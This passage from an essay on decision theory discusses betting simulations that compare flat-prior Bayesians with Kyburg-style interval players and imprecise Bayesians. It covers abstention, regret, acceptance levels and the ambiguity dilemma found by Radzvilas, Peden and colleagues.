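A player who bets by the midpoint acts almost like the Bayesian at the 0.5 level, but Williamson's player still uses a probability of 0.5 at the 0.99 level. Because of this slowness, Williamson's player at the 0.99 level bet on tails in 38.0 of the first 250 games with the 90% coin, whereas someone who knew the coin's bias would have done so in about 25. At the 0.5 level, the figure fell to 28.8.

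Abstaining on tickets priced inside the interval gives up a gain. If the interval is [0.4, 0.6], a player who bets on heads at prices below 0.5 and on tails at prices above it gains an average of 0.05 a game on these tickets. This holds even if the midpoint is a poor estimate. If the true frequency is 0.6, for example, the player gains an average of 0.15 on the heads bets and loses an average of only 0.05 on the tails bets. A maximin player gains nothing on these tickets, and a player who picks at random gains nothing on average. A player who uses regret gives up only a ninth of the gain, because the tickets near the midpoint are worth the least.

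This matches the players' winnings, which the authors plotted separately. The regret player won about as much as the leaders, and the players using maximin and Kyburg's rule did worst. Winnings are also a better measure of a decision rule than the score, because a player who bought only the overpriced tickets on a fair coin would bet on heads and tails equally often, and so get a perfect score while steadily losing money. With the fair coin and a level of 0.99, abstaining cost the maximin player only about 2 units over 250 games, while someone who knew the coin could expect to win about 62.

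The advantage of betting also depends on the prices being random. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the true frequency of heads is 0.6 and always sets the price of a bet on heads at 0.52. A player with the interval [0.4, 0.6] who bets by the midpoint will bet on tails and lose 0.08 a game on average, while a maximin player will abstain and lose nothing. The simulation includes no such bookmaker, so it leaves out one of the best reasons for caution.

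An acceptance level of 0.5 is also hard to reconcile with Kyburg's account of acceptance. The authors point out that he let the level vary with context, and that at 0.5 a player accepts whatever is more probable than not. But Kyburg also held that, at a level of 0.99, we should treat an event with a probability below 0.01 as if it will not happen. At a level of 0.5, this would apply to any event with less than an even chance, including heads on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The players ignore this part of his theory when they bet.

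The simulation doesn't test Kyburg's rules for choosing reference classes. Every toss belongs to only one class with usable statistics, so no intervals conflict and the rules of richness, specificity and strength aren't needed. Any statistician willing to bet by confidence intervals could have played the same way. To test the rules, a simulation would need cases that belong to several overlapping classes with samples of different sizes. Loui's bets on the computer network came closer to this, but he didn't know the true frequencies, so he couldn't compare the players with someone who did.

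### Earlier and later simulations

Kyburg and Teng introduced this kind of test in 1999, in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*. They wanted to compare theories of probability by their results in short series of bets, since most theories lead to similar bets in the long run. According to Radzvilas and colleagues, interval players also did well at the 0.5 level in that study and in their own 2021 study, and no player in either study did better than a Bayesian with a flat prior. The 2021 study found that a Bayesian with a strongly biased prior did surprisingly badly. The Bayesian's success therefore depends partly on the flat prior, much as the interval players' success depends partly on the acceptance level.

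The same team, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, then tested imprecise Bayesians, who conditionalize a whole set of priors. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* pairs such a set with nine decision rules in a contest with the same five coins. The Bayesian with the flat prior won more on average than any of the nine imprecise players. Some of them matched the Bayesian on particular coins, but none did better. The Bayesian was also better at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often defend imprecise probabilities as cautious. Players who abstained early had no winnings to cover their later losses.

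The cause was slow learning. Suppose the set includes a Beta(1, 9) prior and a Beta(9, 1) prior. After four heads in four tosses, the probabilities of heads are 5/14 and 13/14, or about 0.36 and 0.93. If a ticket on heads costs 0.6, the set doesn't determine whether to buy it, but the Bayesian with the flat prior buys it at once. A wider set of priors represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets, which the authors call the *ambiguity dilemma*. Slow learning is a milder form of inertia, and it affects even people whose priors would soon converge. Kyburg's players face a similar choice, because a high acceptance level makes them slower to use true statistics.

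In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) found that players who used Dempster's rule still faced the ambiguity dilemma. The rule had seemed to offer imprecise Bayesians a remedy, since its intervals can be narrower than theirs. Both kinds of player started with the same intervals and used the same decision rules.
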